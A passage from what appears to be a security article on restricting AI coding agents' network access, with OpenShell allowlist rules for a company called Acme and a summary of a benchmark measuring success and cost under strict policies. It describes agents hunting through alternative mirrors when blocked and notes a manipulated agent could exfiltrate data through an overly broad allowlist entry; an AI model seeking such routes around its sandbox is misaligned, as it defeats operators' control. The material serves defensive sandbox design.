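| `*.amazonaws.com` | GET and HEAD on `acme-samples.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` | Tests that write to S3, calls to other AWS services, and scripts that put the bucket's name in the path |
| `api.honeycomb.io` | None | Tests that send real events to Honeycomb |
| `github.com` | Fetching from `acme/shop` only | Pushes, and dependencies that npm downloads from other GitHub repositories |
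| `registry.npmjs.org` | GET on `npm.acme.example`, Acme's mirror | Publishing packages, npm's vulnerability check, and any package that the mirror doesn't carry |

The first rule uses the hostname to restrict the agent to one tenant. The method limit stops the agent from overwriting the sample files, and the proxy can sign the requests with a read-only credential. If the agent runs inside AWS, an endpoint policy can enforce the same limit on the bucket.

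This table has no narrow rule for Honeycomb because only the key identifies the customer. Acme could build a proxy that checks the key, but the agent doesn't need this traffic. A small local server that accepts test events is simpler.

The GitHub rule needs TLS inspection. In OpenShell's format, its main part looks like this:

```yaml
- host: github.com
  port: 443
  protocol: rest
  enforcement: enforce
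  rules:
    - allow:
        method: GET
        path: /acme/shop.git/info/refs
        query:
          service: git-upload-pack
    - allow:
        method: POST
        path: /acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack
```

The `protocol` line makes the proxy check each request, and the `enforcement` line makes it block violations instead of just logging them. The first rule lets git list the project's branches, and the second lets it download them. Acme's copy of the project must use an address ending in `.git`, or the paths won't match. Acme would also add a list of permitted programs, with git as the only entry.

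The most noticeable change is that the agent can no longer push. An automated job outside the sandbox can collect the agent's changes and push them for review. Acme could instead permit pushes to this one repository, which is reasonable if the repository is private, but if it is public, anyone can read what the agent pushes.

OpenShell rejects encoded slashes in paths by default, but npm uses one when it requests a package such as `@acme/ui`. Downloads of these packages from the mirror will fail until Acme turns on `allow_encoded_slash` for that host. Acme should also list the mirror's exact hostname, because OpenShell blocks wildcard entries from reaching a private network address unless the administrator lists that address separately.

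The agent still needs to reach its model provider, so the provider gets a separate rule with a credential check or a tenant-restriction header. Acme can run the new policy in audit mode with harmless data, correct the rules, and then turn on enforcement. It can then run marker tests to check whether a second account can still receive anything.

A narrowed policy can widen again. When OpenShell's agent requests an unlisted host, an operator can approve it, and the approval lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, so an approval given for one afternoon's work can still apply weeks later. Acme should periodically compare the running policy with the saved one.

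### What a strict policy costs in failed tasks

The best measurement of how much restrictions hinder an agent comes from Boundary-Bench, a test published in August 2026. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) paired 12 models with agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex. Each pair attempted 89 command-line tasks three times under each of three policies.

The open policy gave the agent administrator rights and full internet access. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest policy also made most of the file system read-only, further restricted the agent's privileges and limited network access to 205 domains.

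Every pair had a lower success rate under the strictest policy than under the open one, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and a higher average cost per task, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, and its success rate fell by 18.0 points. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models are weak evidence.

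These figures overstate the effect of a network rule, because the policy also restricted files and privileges. Seven tasks were impossible under it. Six required writing to a protected location, and only one was blocked by the network alone, because it needed a file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agent lost administrator rights, and then to 65.1% under the strictest policy. About three-quarters of the loss occurred while the internet was still fully open. The remaining 1.8 points are the combined effect of the network rule, the read-only files and the extra privilege limits.

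Cost followed a different pattern, rising with each restriction. With Grok 4.5, one pass through the tasks cost about $46 under the open policy, $82 without administrator rights and $123 under the strictest policy. About $41 of the $77 increase came with the move to the strictest policy, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that $41 was due to the network.

The 205-domain list was also far too broad to keep tenants apart. Davidovich and colleagues adapted it from Claude Code's default list, and it includes `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.sentry.io`. A company that adopted it would accept the measured loss in performance, and an agent could still send files to a stranger's S3 bucket. The researchers don't claim otherwise, since they measured performance and not security.

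A narrower list would probably have ruled out more of these tasks. The researchers wrote new solutions where the standard one failed, to show that 82 of the tasks were still possible, and some of these solutions relied on the list's breadth. One downloaded a model from an old S3 address because Hugging Face was blocked, and another took protein data from S3. Acme is better placed than the benchmark because it knows which project the agent will work on and can list that project's dependencies in advance.

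The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. In one task, agents that couldn't reach the usual source of R packages tried other mirrors until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository. That persistence helps in ordinary work, but it could also lead a manipulated agent to the one overly permissive entry on an allowlist.

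A strict policy also causes false alarms. No attacker was involved in these tests, yet the network blocked at least one request in about a quarter of the strict-policy runs with complete records. Those runs averaged 10.5 blocked requests each. A security team that investigates every blocked request will waste most of its time, so it makes more sense to look first at blocked uploads and at requests to hosts unrelated to the project.

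The benchmark's proxy returned a 403 error without an explanation, whereas General Reasoning's proxy returns the reason for the refusal. An explanation might reduce the number of times the agent retries, though neither group measured this.

Before it runs an agent, an organisation can estimate much of the drop in success that stricter rules will cause. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, the success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a rewritten solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Acme can do a similar check by running its normal installation and tests under the new rules. If a script fails there, the agent will probably struggle at the same point, and a developer can fix the script or add one exact entry to the allowlist before the agent spends hours looking for a workaround.
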